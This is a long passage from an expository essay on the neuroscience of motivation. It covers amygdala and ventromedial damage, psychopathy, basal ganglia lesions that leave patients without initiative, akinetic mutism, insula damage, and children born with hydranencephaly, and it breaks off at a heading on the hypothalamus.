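The people with basolateral amygdala damage refused to kill one person to save five, but Lockwood and colleagues cite evidence that patients with ventromedial damage are unusually willing to accept such a sacrifice. The difference is clearest in cases like the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop a runaway trolley is to push someone off a bridge into its path. Most people recoil from doing that. In a study that Scheffer and colleagues cite, patients with ventromedial damage had weaker bodily reactions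 than usual before making harmful choices in imaginary dilemmas. Someone who recoils less has less reason to reject trading one life for five.

A weaker aversion to causing harm is a simpler explanation for their answers than greater concern for the five people on the track. Greater concern is unlikely because, in the handle experiment, patients with similar damage did less than other people for a stranger when helping took real effort.

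The two groups seem to show a double dissociation between aversion to harming someone and concern for the overall result, but the comparison is rough because the evidence comes from separate experiments in different countries. Patients with ventromedial damage are also not coldly calculating in general. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other player refuses, neither gets anything. These patients reject more unfair offers than other people do, even though they would gain money by accepting.

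### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a lasting pattern of callousness, shallow emotion and weak attachment to others, usually combined with antisocial behavior. People with it are not missing any part of the brain. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* reports that its extreme form affects 1 to 2 percent of the population and as many as half of violent offenders. Signs can appear early in childhood, and studies attribute 43 to 71 percent of the variation in its core traits to genetic differences. Harsh parenting has little relation to how badly children with these traits behave, though it tends to make other children more antisocial. The traits seem to vary by degree across the population, so any dividing line between psychopaths and other people is partly arbitrary.

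People with psychopathic traits have IQs across the ordinary range, and little evidence supports the popular idea that they are unusually clever. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose case studies shaped the modern description of psychopathy, found that psychopaths were typically free of delusions and irrational thinking.

Researchers disagree about how well psychopaths understand morality. In some experiments, psychopathic prisoners had trouble telling moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking out of turn. In others, they did about as well as other prisoners. Psychopaths do generally know what society forbids.

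Motivation may be the larger problem. Scheffer and colleagues describe research in which psychopathic offenders did not show empathy spontaneously but did when experimenters encouraged them to. They apparently had the ability but did not use it, much like the sociopaths Byrnes knew.

Other motives remain strong. Psychopaths get angry at least as readily as other people, and money, sex and excitement attract them. Besides concern for others, they lack much of the usual capacity for fear. One bank robber told the psychologist Robert Hare that tellers shook when he robbed them and that one had vomited, but he didn't know why. When Hare asked how he would feel if someone pointed a gun at him, he described what he would do rather than what he would feel.

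Brain scans have given some clues about the cause. Scheffer and colleagues cite studies that link psychopathy to a smaller ventromedial prefrontal cortex and to weaker responses there to frightened faces. Other studies have reported smaller or less responsive amygdalae. Critics reply that many of these studies were small, their results vary, and reviews have tended to emphasize positive findings over negative ones. The reported differences are also averages, and the groups overlap so much that no scan can identify a psychopath. Even a reliable difference might result from drug use or head injuries, which are common among prisoners.

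Patients with brain damage are another reason to be cautious about these explanations. S.M. has almost no amygdala, yet she says she gave her only coat to a homeless man, and she has never been convicted of a crime. This suggests that a faulty amygdala is not enough to cause psychopathy. Ventromedial damage resembles psychopathy more closely, but still imperfectly. Psychopaths often use violence to get something, as in a robbery, while the two Iowa patients were impulsive and made childishly transparent attempts to hide what they had done. Psychopathy may involve both regions, the connections between them, or a difference in innate drives.

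## Basal ganglia and medial frontal damage: intelligence without initiative

Some people with damage deep inside both hemispheres, usually to the basal ganglia or the medial frontal cortex, pursue almost nothing. These two regions work together to start actions. People with this damage can sit in the same place all day and say that their minds are empty, yet they answer questions sensibly and solve test problems when asked. Their loss of motivation is broader than that of psychopaths, who may care little about other people but eagerly pursue money and excitement.

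### The loop between the cortex and the basal ganglia

Signals travel from the cortex to the striatum, whose main parts are the caudate nucleus and the putamen, then to the globus pallidus (or pallidum), the thalamus, and back to the frontal cortex. Habib (2004), in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, describes five of these loops, which run in parallel through different parts of the frontal lobes. One starts in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner face of each frontal lobe, and runs through the lower part of the striatum. The amygdala and hippocampus also send it information about what things are worth and what happened in the past. Habib argues that this "limbic loop" turns wanting something into acting on it.

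The loop has to learn which actions pay, and many researchers think that dopamine teaches it. In the standard theory, neurons in the midbrain release more dopamine when an outcome is better than expected and less when it is worse. Extra dopamine strengthens the connections between cortex and striatum that were active just beforehand, which makes the same action more likely next time. A simple version of the rule is:

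new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate)

Suppose someone expects 2 pence for pressing a button but gets 10. With a learning rate of 0.5, their estimate rises from 2 to 6. If the button pays 10 again, the surprise is smaller and the estimate rises only to 8. Dopamine also seems to affect how much effort people make for rewards they already know about. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) cites evidence for both roles.

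### People who act only when prompted

In 1981 the Paris neurologist Dominique Laplane described a 25-year-old businessman who had suffered brain damage after a wasp sting. He would lie awake on his bed for hours, asking no questions and expressing no interest in anybody, but he could still play high-level bridge when prompted (Schmidt, Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues, 2008, *Disconnecting force from money*). Neurologists call the condition auto-activation deficit, psychic akinesia or athymhormia. Two French psychiatrists coined the last term in 1922 from the Greek for mood and impulse.

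*Obsessive-compulsive and other behavioural changes with bilateral basal ganglia lesions* (Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues, 1989) describes eight patients who had lost their drive but kept their intellect after damage mainly to the pallidum on both sides. *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* (Levy and Dubois, 2006) classes auto-activation deficit as the most severe form of apathy.

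A 19-year-old woman had damage to both pallida from carbon monoxide poisoning. Her parents left her on a bench in their Corsican village one morning for a short rest and found her in the same place after sunset. Another time, she was badly sunburned on a beach because she stayed where she was when the shadow of her umbrella moved.

Two other patients had more detailed tests. One was KD, a 41-year-old man whose strokes had damaged the internal part of the pallidum on both sides. His verbal and performance IQs were in the normal range. He had been exuberant and outgoing, but after the strokes he lost his job and did not apply for unemployment benefit. He had loved music, yet when he moved to a new apartment he "couldn't be bothered" to set up his music system. He spent most of the day at home, waiting for his flatmates to come back and cook.

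*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes LD, a 26-year-old kitchen worker whose circulation collapsed after a heroin overdose. The lack of oxygen damaged the putamen and pallidum on both sides, mostly in their upper parts. He did not speak or start any activity unless prompted, and he said his mind was completely empty. Fifteen months later he scored 99 on a test of nonverbal reasoning and 79 on a verbal IQ test. He had only eight years of schooling, which may have lowered his verbal score. He also had serious trouble with memory and planning, and some damage outside the basal ganglia, so his case is less pure than KD's.

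These patients generally don't seem depressed or bored, and they don't complain or report sadness. Habib followed a university professor for seven years after the professor had small strokes in both caudate nuclei. Before the strokes, he started work at three in the morning. Afterward, he would sit silently in front of his neurologist until asked a question. When asked what he had been thinking about, he said "no idea, no question, no thought at all."

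The emptiness is not always complete. One of Laplane's patients felt an absolute need to count until he reached a multiple of nine. Some patients whose minds were blank during the day reported dreams when researchers woke them from REM sleep, according to Medical Xpress' *Dreaming is still possible even when the mind is blank* (2013). Their brains could evidently still produce thoughts and images, but rarely did so unprompted during the day.

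### Food, friends and family

The patients usually lose interest in people they love as well. Habib describes a retired police officer with damage to both caudate nuclei who showed no concern for his relatives or himself. A traveling salesman with small strokes on both sides of the thalamus was indifferent to visitors and gifts. KD lost interest in other people and no longer wanted to go out, and his friends told him he had become boring.

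But the loss extends beyond social motivation. The police officer did not ask for food even after going more than 24 hours without eating, and he ate dishes he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as his old favorites. The professor said he had no appetite and ate only on principle. Byrnes's account would predict that hunger survives damage to the striatum, but a person might need the loop to notice hunger or act on it.

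Habib cites experimental evidence that animals need the lower part of the pallidum to show normal pleasure at a sweet taste, a reaction that requires no learning. This suggests that some innate reactions depend on tissue outside the hypothalamus and brainstem. The finding raises a question for Byrnes but doesn't refute him, because he doesn't list the pallidum among the structures that learn from scratch.

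It is also unclear whether patients have stopped loving their families or just don't show it. Schmidt and colleagues say patients may react appropriately to good or bad news before returning to their usual neutral state. Habib thinks prompting does not restore emotional expression, but allows that patients may still feel emotions. LD said he had no feelings but might have some in an exceptionally intense situation.

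### Knowing the reward without working for it

Schmidt and colleagues tested whether 13 patients with auto-activation deficit would work harder for more money. When told how hard to squeeze a handle, the patients did about as well as 13 people with unmedicated Parkinson's disease. The patients' skin also responded normally to the amounts of money on offer. But when a stronger squeeze earned more, they did not squeeze harder for larger sums, while the people with Parkinson's did. Patients with ventromedial damage, by contrast, worked normally for themselves and put in less effort only for a stranger.

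Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the damage disconnects the value of a reward from the effort to get it. The skin response can't prove that the patients wanted the money, because it measures arousal, which has many causes. Still, the patients evidently registered that the amounts differed and had the strength to respond.

Researchers disagree about how the damage causes this effect. Laplane thought the basal ganglia normally activate the frontal cortex, and scans of seven of his patients showed low activity there. Habib thinks the damage breaks the limbic loop. The police officer's frontal blood flow was normal, and damage at several points in the loop causes much the same symptoms. One patient had a stroke in the right caudate nucleus and another several years later in the fibers beneath the left medial frontal cortex. He became inert only after the second stroke, when the loop was broken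 on both sides.

### Treatment with dopamine drugs

KD's doctors treated him with levodopa, which the body converts into dopamine, and later with ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors. Adam and colleagues measured the effects with two games that KD played by moving his eyes.

In one game, a light changed from red to amber to green, and he had to look at a target as soon as it turned green. The sooner he looked after the light turned green, the more he won, up to £1.50, but he lost 10 pence if he looked too early. People need about 200 milliseconds to react, so the largest prizes went to those who guessed when the green light would come. Healthy people looked early on 42 percent of turns and KD on only 8 percent. In the other game, targets appeared on the left or right, but only one side paid, and that side changed from time to time.

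| Who was playing | Average winnings per turn in the traffic-light game | How much faster the eyes moved to the paying side |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 18 pence | 13 milliseconds |
| KD before treatment | 14 pence | 1 millisecond |
| KD after months on levodopa | 23 pence | 36 milliseconds |
| KD after stopping levodopa | 14 pence | No reliable difference |
| KD on ropinirole | 27 pence | 25 milliseconds |

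His daily life improved too, moderately on levodopa and markedly on 4 milligrams of ropinirole a day. He talked more spontaneously, got on better with people and found a job. His apathy score fell from 8 out of 12 to 4, the highest score in the normal range. A drug can't create an interest in particular people, so he had probably kept some wish for company after the strokes.

When KD stopped taking levodopa, his winnings fell back despite months of practice. If dopamine had only helped him learn the game, he should have kept most of the gain. He seems to have needed dopamine to make the effort as well.

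LD took up to 750 milligrams of levodopa a day without any benefit. The drug may have helped only KD because his intact striatum gave it healthy tissue to act on, while LD's was badly damaged, but two patients are too few to be sure. Three years after his overdose, LD's scores for emotional indifference and loss of drive had improved by about 75 percent without the drug, and he was choosing films and going shopping regularly. Some of KD's improvement in daily life could also have been natural recovery, though that would not explain why his winnings fell when he stopped the drug.

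### Akinetic mutism

People with akinetic mutism are awake and physically able to move, but they hardly move or speak and seem indifferent to pain, thirst and hunger. *On the pathophysiology and treatment of akinetic mutism* (2020) places the condition at the severe end of a spectrum of disorders that reduce initiative. People with auto-activation deficit usually give sensible, if brief, answers to questions, while those with akinetic mutism may not respond at all.

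The classic cause of akinetic mutism is damage to the anterior cingulate cortex on both sides. In *Akinetic mutism and bilateral anterior cerebral artery occlusion*, Freemon described three patients with blockages in both of the arteries that supply the inner faces of the frontal lobes. He suspected that damage to the cingulate cortex was responsible but could not rule out the basal ganglia or thalamus. *A Case of Bilateral Globus Pallidus Infarction Onset With Mental Disorder* (2026) reports akinetic mutism after strokes in the globus pallidus on both sides, so damage to the basal ganglia can have the same effect.

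Extensive cingulate damage does not always make a person mute. *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage* (Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, 2012) describes a patient who had lost much of the anterior cingulate, insula and medial prefrontal cortex on both sides but was still self-aware and could take part in tests. The surviving tissue may have been enough to prevent mutism, or the patient may have recovered from an earlier, more severe state.

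*Episodically Remitting Akinetic Mutism Following Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* describes a man who stayed wherever people put him and made no effort to eat or use the toilet. Then his old personality suddenly returned, and he asked about the sale of his beloved fishing boat. After a night's sleep he was mute again. His personality came back several more times, usually after a seizure. His attachment to the boat had evidently survived, but he would not believe he had had a stroke, so he was a poor witness to what the mute state had been like. LD, who recovered from the milder condition, said that his emotions, thoughts and dreams had increased or returned.

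Patients may recover fully if the tissue has stopped working only temporarily. *Reversible Akinetic Mutism after Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Haemorrhage* reports two patients who recovered quickly and whose scans showed no permanent damage to the cingulate cortex. Swelling and pressure may have disabled the cortex for a time.

### Recent research on apathy

About a third of people who have a stroke become apathetic, usually much less severely than KD. In *Lower reward sensitivity in frontostriatal stroke* (2025), Sánchez-Kuhn, Fernández-Martín and colleagues studied 32 patients with damage to the frontal lobes or basal ganglia but no diagnosed cognitive impairment. The patients chose repeatedly between two colored squares, one of which usually won points. They were less likely than 22 healthy people to repeat a choice that had just won points. Depression may account for part of the difference,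 since 12 of the patients were taking antidepressants.

*Neural correlates of pure apathy in multiple sclerosis* (2026) found that damage to the caudate and putamen on both sides was more common in people who were apathetic but not depressed, but they also had more damage elsewhere, including the hippocampus. *Poststroke apathy* reports that depression, cognitive impairment and other neurological problems predict apathy after a stroke better than the location of the damage. The best single location explained only 11 percent of the variation between patients. The loop is therefore a convincing explanation for KD's inertia but only a partial one for ordinary apathy.

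Treatment trials have done little to follow up KD's case. *Treatment of apathy in stroke patients* (Ruiz-Franco, Amaya-Pascasio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten trials with 2,359 patients, and none tested a dopamine drug. In one trial, patients taking a placebo were 3.47 times as likely to develop apathy as those taking the antidepressant escitalopram. But that trial tested prevention rather than treatment, and in a much larger trial of another antidepressant, fluoxetine, apathy scores rose in both groups.

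A person can also have trouble starting one kind of activity without losing motivation. *Role for Left Dorsomedial Prefrontal Cortex in Self-Generated, but not Externally Cued, Language Production* (2025) describes patients who, after surgery on the left medial frontal lobe, had difficulty producing speech of their own but could speak when a task supplied the words or a cue. They still tried to communicate, and most recovered within a month.

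### Solving problems and starting them

A normal IQ score doesn't show that a patient can think on their own initiative, because the examiner chooses the problem, says when to begin and waits for an answer. KD could reason well in those conditions but did not plan how to find work or claim benefits. General intelligence includes that kind of planning, so he had lost the use of part of it, even if he still had the underlying ability.

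Still, patients' recoveries suggest that reasoning and initiative depend on partly different circuits. The salesman with thalamic damage had trouble with memory and abstract reasoning at first. These problems disappeared within a year, but he remained as inert as before. LD regained much of his drive but still had trouble planning. Riveros and colleagues also cite one patient with damage to the lower pallidum who lost initiative but could plan normally, and another with damage to the upper pallidum who had the opposite problem. Each comparison rests on one patient of each kind.

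The patients may also have lost the ability to learn from feedback, which the standard theory attributes to the loop. In one test, the professor had to work out how to sort cards when told only whether each choice was right. He had not found the first rule after 50 tries, despite his excellent memory and high general ability. In the first session of the traffic-light game, healthy people learned from feedback to move early more often, but KD did not improve.

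Initiative matters for how a child becomes intelligent. The professor had learned his subject decades before his strokes, and even the Corsican woman was 19 and had grown up with a working loop. A baby learns by reaching for things, babbling and seeing what happens, and an older child asks questions. A child who did none of this without prompting would have far less to learn from, and might learn less from each success or failure. Constant prompting by parents and teachers might partly make up for this.

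Diseases that damage the striatum in infancy could provide better evidence. One is glutaric aciduria type 1, an inherited metabolic disorder that can damage the striatum on both sides of the brain. But it can also cause severe movement problems, so a child who rarely starts anything may want to act and be physically unable to. If a child lost most of the striatum that early and still learned normally, that would show that people don't need an intact loop to acquire intelligence. A low intelligence score would be harder to interpret, because the disease can damage other parts of the brain too.

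## Feeling and social response with little or no cortex

Children born with almost no cerebral cortex rarely learn any words, but most of their families say they smile at familiar voices, and some of the children call out when left alone. KD, by contrast, reasoned normally but lost interest in other people. The children's behavior also bears on whether feelings depend on the cortex at all, which researchers have often investigated by studying one part of it, the insula.

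### Patient B. and the insula

Brain scans show activity in the front part of the insula, which receives signals about the state of the body, when people feel muscle pain, empathize with a loved one in pain, or sense that they control their own hand movements. In *How do you feel — now?*, Craig argued from findings like these that this region underlies all subjective feelings.

A scan can show that a region is active during a feeling, but not that the feeling depends on it. Damasio, Damasio and Tranel (2013), in *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula*, tested Craig's idea more rigorously with a man known as B. A herpes infection of the brain had destroyed his insula on both sides, and researchers had studied him for two decades. The paper reports that every aspect of feeling was intact, including emotions and bodily feelings such as pain.

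At a congress in Berlin, Damasio presented an interview with a man who had the same damage, probably B. *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* reproduces part of the interview. When asked what he would say if someone told him he wasn't there, the man replied that the person must have gone "blind and deaf." When the interviewer suggested that his mind was really somebody else's, he asked when the brain transplant had taken place. His answers show a sense of self and apparently a sense of humor, though they reveal less about hunger or pain.

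*Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a more direct test of pain in a patient who had lost much of the insula, anterior cingulate cortex and amygdala on both sides to encephalitis. The patient put one hand at a time into water that was either painfully cold or warm, without knowing which to expect. In all four cold trials, the patient reported pain, showed it in face and voice, and pulled away. The warm water caused no pain. The patient may be R., whom Philippi and colleagues found to be self-aware. Patches of R.'s insula survived, so B. is stronger evidence against Craig's view.

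Pain asymbolia is harder to explain, because people with smaller injuries can tell that something is painful but hardly react to it. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 published cases. The injuries often include part of the insula and the nearby parietal cortex. The neurologist Norman Geschwind suggested that such an injury cuts the route from sensory cortex to the amygdala, but the patient in the cold-water test had extensive amygdala damage and still suffered. Perhaps the parietal damage matters more, or a malfunctioning insula disrupts the response to pain more than a missing one. The insula probably contributes to some feelings, since *Damage to the right insula disrupts the perception of affective touch* reports that stroke patients perceive pleasant touch differently.

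Damasio and his colleagues infer that feelings arise first below the cortex. Signals from the body travel through the nerves and blood to nuclei in the brainstem, which pass them to the insula and other cortical areas. Damasio and Carvalho (2013) say that both the upper brainstem and the cortex contain maps of the body's changing state. On this view, the brainstem maps are enough for a basic feeling of pain or thirst, while the cortex connects the feeling to decisions and imagination.

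B.'s case fits this theory but can't establish it, because he still had other cortex that might have supported his feelings. People with hardly any cortex would provide a better test.

### What hydranencephaly destroys

In hydranencephaly, most of the cerebral hemispheres die before birth and fluid takes their place. In hydrocephalus, by contrast, fluid squeezes the cortex but does not replace it. Hydranencephaly affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 births, according to *Unveiling what is absent within*. The most common explanation is a blockage in both internal carotid arteries, which supply much of the cerebrum. *A rare variation of hydranencephaly* describes experiments in which Myers tied off the carotid arteries and jugular veins of monkey fetuses and returned them to the womb, and the monkeys were born with hydranencephaly.

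The brainstem and cerebellum usually survive, and the thalamus and basal ganglia often do too. Many children also keep some cortex at the back of the brain, on the underside of the temporal lobes or along the midline. Merker (2007) warns in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* that this tissue may have lost its connections or stopped working.

A newborn with hydranencephaly can look healthy. *Hydranencephaly* reports that such babies usually suck, swallow and move their arms and legs normally, so doctors may not discover the condition for months. The babies later develop seizures, stiff or floppy muscles, and trouble controlling body temperature. *Unveiling what is absent within* reports that most of these children die within weeks or months, although survival past age five is becoming more common.

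Aleman and Merker (2014), in *Consciousness without cortex*, give a more hopeful picture of survival. They traced 357 people through a family support group and found that only a small, fairly constant share died at each age. The oldest was 35. But parents whose baby dies within days are less likely to join a support group, so its records probably miss many early deaths.

### Four children at home and five at Disney World

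Doctors have routinely classified these children as in a vegetative state, in which a person wakes and sleeps but is aware of nothing. Aleman and Merker point out that an expert task force gave hydranencephaly as an example of this state in 1994 without citing evidence.

In 1999, the neurologist Alan Shewmon and his colleagues published a study of four children born with little or no cortex. They examined the children at home with their families and judged all four to be conscious. Andersson (2020), in *Are children who are born without a cerebral cortex conscious?*, writes that the children interacted socially and seemed capable of both joy and suffering, and that nobody had documented such children at home before.

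Bjorn Merker, a neuroscientist, joined an internet group for parents in 2003 and read more than 26,000 of their messages. The next year he spent a week with five of the families and filmed four hours of video. The children were between 10 months and 5 years old. They smiled and laughed when they were pleased, and cried or arched their backs when they were not. When a familiar adult played with a child, the child could go from smiling to giggling to great excitement. Some children preferred a particular toy, tune or video. A few kicked at hanging trinkets to make a noise or used switches to turn on toys, and seemed pleased with the result.

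Merker had no comparison group and was already developing a theory that predicted such behavior. Still, trained observers saw the children directly in both studies, and their descriptions agree.

### What caregivers reported

Aleman and Merker's survey covers many more children. In 2006 and 2007, 108 caregivers answered questions about the child they cared for. Of these children, 29 had already died. About 90 caregivers answered each question.

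| Question about the child | Answered yes |
|---|---|
| Feels pain | 96% |
| Can hear | 93% |
| Knows the immediate family | 91% |
| Smiles | 89% |
| One person can comfort the child better than another | 89% |
| Recognizes certain voices | 88% |
| Can call attention to himself or herself | 67% |
| Has a favorite activity | 61% |
| Anticipates events, such as a regular TV program | 37% |
| Can make choices | 27% |
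| Reaches for objects | 26% |
| Gives hugs or kisses | 26% |
| Has a way of answering yes or no | 15% |
| Uses any words meaningfully | 14% |
| Has ever touched or turned to a part of the body that hurt | 9% |

When asked about the child's usual mood, 58 of 98 caregivers chose "happy," 25 "quiet" and 13 "irritable," and the other two couldn't tell.

Fifty-five caregivers described when the child was most likely to call for attention, usually by crying or shouting. Thirty-one named social situations, 11 named bodily needs such as hunger, and six named both. One boy would squeal in the living room until his family came from the kitchen to talk to him. His squealing suggests that he wanted company, whereas smiling when spoken to might show only that he enjoyed it.

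Language and deliberate action rarely develop. Most caregivers said the child did not understand speech, although 66 percent said the child responded to their name. Blindness and cerebral palsy probably explain much of the children's failure to reach for objects, and could hide some understanding. But neither condition normally prevents a child from learning what words mean. The children's intelligence is therefore very limited, even if no standard test could measure it fairly.

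### Hopeful parents, leftover cortex and reflexes

Parents who love a disabled child may see recognition in a chance smile, but Aleman and Merker argue that their respondents did not simply give the most flattering answers. Nearly all said the child felt pain, but 91 percent had never seen the child touch or turn to the place that hurt, a reaction that would have been easy to imagine. Most also said the child gave no hugs or kisses. They reported good hearing but poor sight, as the anatomy predicts, although few parents would have known that.

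This shows that the caregivers were discriminating, but they could still have been wrong about some things. Hope probably influences answers to a question like "Does your child know you?" more than answers to one about sore limbs. The families were also volunteers from support groups, who may have given their children unusually good care. Aleman and Merker mention a woman in an institution whose behavior did resemble a vegetative state. They suspect that children need affection and stimulation to develop these responses, but she may also have had worse brain damage.

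The remaining patches of cortex could account for some of what the children do. Merker's main counterargument is that the children hear better than they see, even though the disease often spares some visual cortex and rarely spares auditory cortex. If they depended on leftover cortex, they should see better than they hear. The brainstem's hearing circuits are intact, while the disease often damages the optic nerve.

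That is a strong argument about hearing but a weaker one about emotion, because the surviving tissue sometimes includes medial frontal cortex, a region involved in motivation. The survey had no detailed information about where each child's damage was, so it can't show whether children with more of this tissue were more sociable. A case from 1926 shows that smiling, at least, doesn't require any cortex. The neurologist Eduard Gamper filmed a girl in his care who smiled in the normal human way. After her death, he found no brain tissue above the thalamus, and the thalamus itself had not worked.

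Many of these children respond differently depending on who is there. One child was quiet when a relative picked her up but cried when a stranger touched her. In written answers about telling family from strangers, 60 percent of caregivers described the child avoiding strangers, becoming still or showing distress. Such children must have learned who is familiar. Smiling and crying can be reflexes, but a simple reflex produces much the same response to the same stimulus, and these children's responses are more flexible than that. This flexibility alone doesn't prove that they feel anything.

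### Rats and cats without a cortex

Experimenters can remove the cortex from a healthy animal, which leaves less uncertainty about what survives. The animals can also move around, so their behavior shows more about what they want.

Panksepp and colleagues (1994) removed the cortex from newborn rats and later watched them play (*Effects of Neonatal Decortication on the Social Play of Juvenile Rats*). Young rats wrestle, and one often pins the other on its back. When two rats without a cortex played together, they pinned each other about half as often as usual and for less time. But they played just as vigorously and invited other rats to play as often as normal rats did. When a rat without a cortex played with a normal one, the number of pins was normal.

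The loss seems to have affected the rats' skill and sense of touch more than their desire to play. Removing only the parietal cortex, which processes touch, reduced pinning by 65 percent. Also numbing the skin on these rats' backs stopped pinning completely, while numbing normal rats only reduced it. *Toward a Neuroscientific Understanding of Play* similarly reports that circuits below the cortex supply the motivation to play, while frontal cortex helps a rat coordinate its movements with its partner's and adjust to the partner's social status.

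Adult rats that lost their cortex soon after birth can groom, swim, eat and defend themselves. They can also mate and raise pups, but they leave out parts of normal mating and are less competent mothers. They do as well as other rats on several learning tests, but they lose some skilled movements. Merker reports that a casual visitor to the laboratory would not notice anything wrong with them, though an expert would see oddities in their posture and movement.

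Cats that lost their cortex in infancy also feed, groom themselves, mate and care for their young. They find their way by sight and touch, and experimenters trained two of them to choose the correct arm of a T-shaped maze using visual cues. This shows that the two cats could learn, but choosing between two arms is much simpler than planning or solving unfamiliar problems.

These experiments show that a mammal can want food, a mate, a playmate and its own young without a cortex, but not how much a human could do without one. A rat without a cortex can run and climb, while a child with hydranencephaly usually has severe cerebral palsy, so people evidently depend more on the cortex for movement and may depend on it more for other things. The operations also spare the basal ganglia, which Merker thinks are necessary for some of the animals' behavior.

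### Merker's case for a conscious brainstem

Merker goes further and argues that the upper brainstem can support consciousness by itself. He uses "consciousness" to mean having any experience at all, such as seeing a light or feeling pain. A person can be conscious in this sense without thinking about the experience or having any idea of a self.

Merker argues that every moving animal has to choose what to attend to, what to do and which need to satisfy first, and that these choices affect one another. For example, food on the left is worth approaching only if the animal is hungry and no predator is closer. He thinks the upper brainstem brings these choices together into a single decision about what to do next. The superior colliculus, in the roof of the midbrain, combines sight, sound and touch into a map of the surroundings. It connects to regions that handle needs and emotions, including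 the hypothalamus, and to others that select actions. He proposes that experience is the form in which the brain presents the options.

For example, people breathe without noticing it until something blocks the airway. Then they have to act at once, by clearing the obstruction or moving to better air, and they become conscious of their breathing through a powerful feeling of suffocation. Carbon dioxide produced that feeling in S.M. even though she had almost no amygdala.

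Merker draws some of his evidence from the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper, who in 1954 summarized 750 epilepsy operations. The patients had only local anesthetic, so they could talk while surgeons removed large pieces of cortex, and they never lost consciousness during the removal. Electrically stimulating the upper brainstem and nearby regions also tends to produce complete, natural-looking actions, such as exploring or defending, while stimulating elsewhere more often produces fragments of behavior.

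The surgical patients all kept a great deal of cortex, so their cases can't show what happens when little or none remains. Adults who suffer massive damage to the cortex on both sides typically enter a vegetative state. Merker proposes that a mature brainstem relies on signals from the cortex and stops working properly when it loses them, while a brainstem that never received them develops differently.

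Merker also points to absence seizures, in which a person stares blankly and stops responding for a few seconds. In the survey, 60 percent of caregivers said their child had such lapses, and most of those asked found it easy to tell when the child was back. Merker reasons that a child can lose consciousness for a moment only if she normally has it. But caregivers observe a break in responsiveness, so the argument already assumes that a responsive child is having experiences.

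Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, accepts that the brainstem is crucial for being awake but thinks that experience also requires the thalamus and cortex. *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* says there is overwhelming evidence that children with little or no cortex wake, respond and have preferences, but asks whether they have subjective experience. Because the children can't report whether they do, the paper suggests checking whether their sleep has phases like REM and non-REM sleep in other people. Even a clear result would be indirect evidence, because a sleep pattern is not itself an experience.

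*Methodological issues in consciousness research* describes a third position, defended by a researcher named Smith, that the children have experiences but lack the usual ability to use them in thought. Smith relies on the children's different emotional responses to caregivers and strangers, so his argument also depends on inferring experience from behavior.

The dispute bears on medical care. Merker reports that doctors are sometimes surprised when parents ask for pain relief for a crying child during a medical procedure. If there is a reasonable chance that the child can suffer, withholding an anesthetic on theoretical grounds is hard to defend. Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw* adds that if Merker is right, nearly all vertebrates are conscious, because their brainstems have a similar design.

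### Wanting company without general intelligence

These children's behavior is motivated, whether or not they are conscious. They seek some things, avoid others and respond differently to different people. Together with patients who reason well but care less about others, they show a double dissociation between general intelligence and at least one part of social motivation, the desire for company.

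Byrnes's hypothesis predicts that children with almost no cortex should still show pleasure and distress, and they do. This supports the hypothesis, although Merker and Damasio would predict the same thing. But recognizing a grandmother's voice takes learning. Two parts of Byrnes's Learning Subsystem, the striatum and cerebellum, often survive in hydranencephaly, so the children's social responses may depend on both innate drives and modest learning outside the cortex. Gamper's girl, who had lost even the use of her thalamus, is closer to a test of the brainstem alone, but the main thing known about her social behavior is that she smiled.

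There is much less evidence that the children care how other people feel. Merker includes a photograph of a three-year-old girl reacting as she holds her baby brother. Her parents had put the baby in her arms and were facing her attentively, so she may have been responding to the baby, her parents or their attention. To be concerned about her brother, she would have to notice that he was upset and mind it for his sake, and neither the home visits nor the survey tested that.

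## Hypothalamus and brainstem: drives after partial damage

Children born with almost no cortex seem to depend heavily on the hypothalamus and brainstem to enjoy company. Nobody survives the loss of these two structures, even with a healthy cortex, so doctors see only partial damage, which usually also disturbs hormones, sleep, appetite or neighboring tissue. The human evidence is therefore weaker for these structures than for any other part of the brain, and most of what researchers know about drive circuits comes from animals.

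### What a person can survive

The brainstem controls breathing, and its upper part contains the cells and fibers that keep the cortex awake. Even a small injury there can cause a coma. A ventilator can keep the body alive for a time after the whole brainstem has stopped working, but the person never wakes, and British doctors treat this state as death.

Some brainstem injuries leave the mind intact. In locked-in syndrome, a stroke typically destroys the front of the pons (the middle part of the brainstem) and cuts the fibers that carry commands from the cortex to the body. The person is awake and can think but can usually move only their eyes. Because the stroke spares the arousal circuits further back in the brainstem, the condition shows only that people can think without these motor fibers.

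No published case seems to describe anyone living without a hypothalamus, but a person can live without a pituitary gland, which hangs beneath the hypothalamus and releases hormones under its control. *Coexistence of Incontinentia Pigmenti and Pituitary Aplasia in a Female Child* (2026) reports a girl whose scan showed no pituitary in the usual place, though she may have had patches of pituitary tissue elsewhere. Doctors can replace most of the missing hormones with hydrocortisone, thyroxine, growth hormone, sex hormones and desmopressin. Desmopressin replaces vasopressin, which makes the kidneys retain water.

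Patients can't safely stop some of these drugs. *Pallister–Hall syndrome diagnosed in a young man after an acute adrenal crisis* describes an 18-year-old whose pituitary had failed because of a hypothalamic tumor. After a week without his medicine, he arrived at an emergency room vomiting, with low blood pressure and low blood sugar. Someone with no hypothalamus would need all of these hormones and would still lack normal hunger, thirst and temperature control.

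### How a few cells make an animal thirsty

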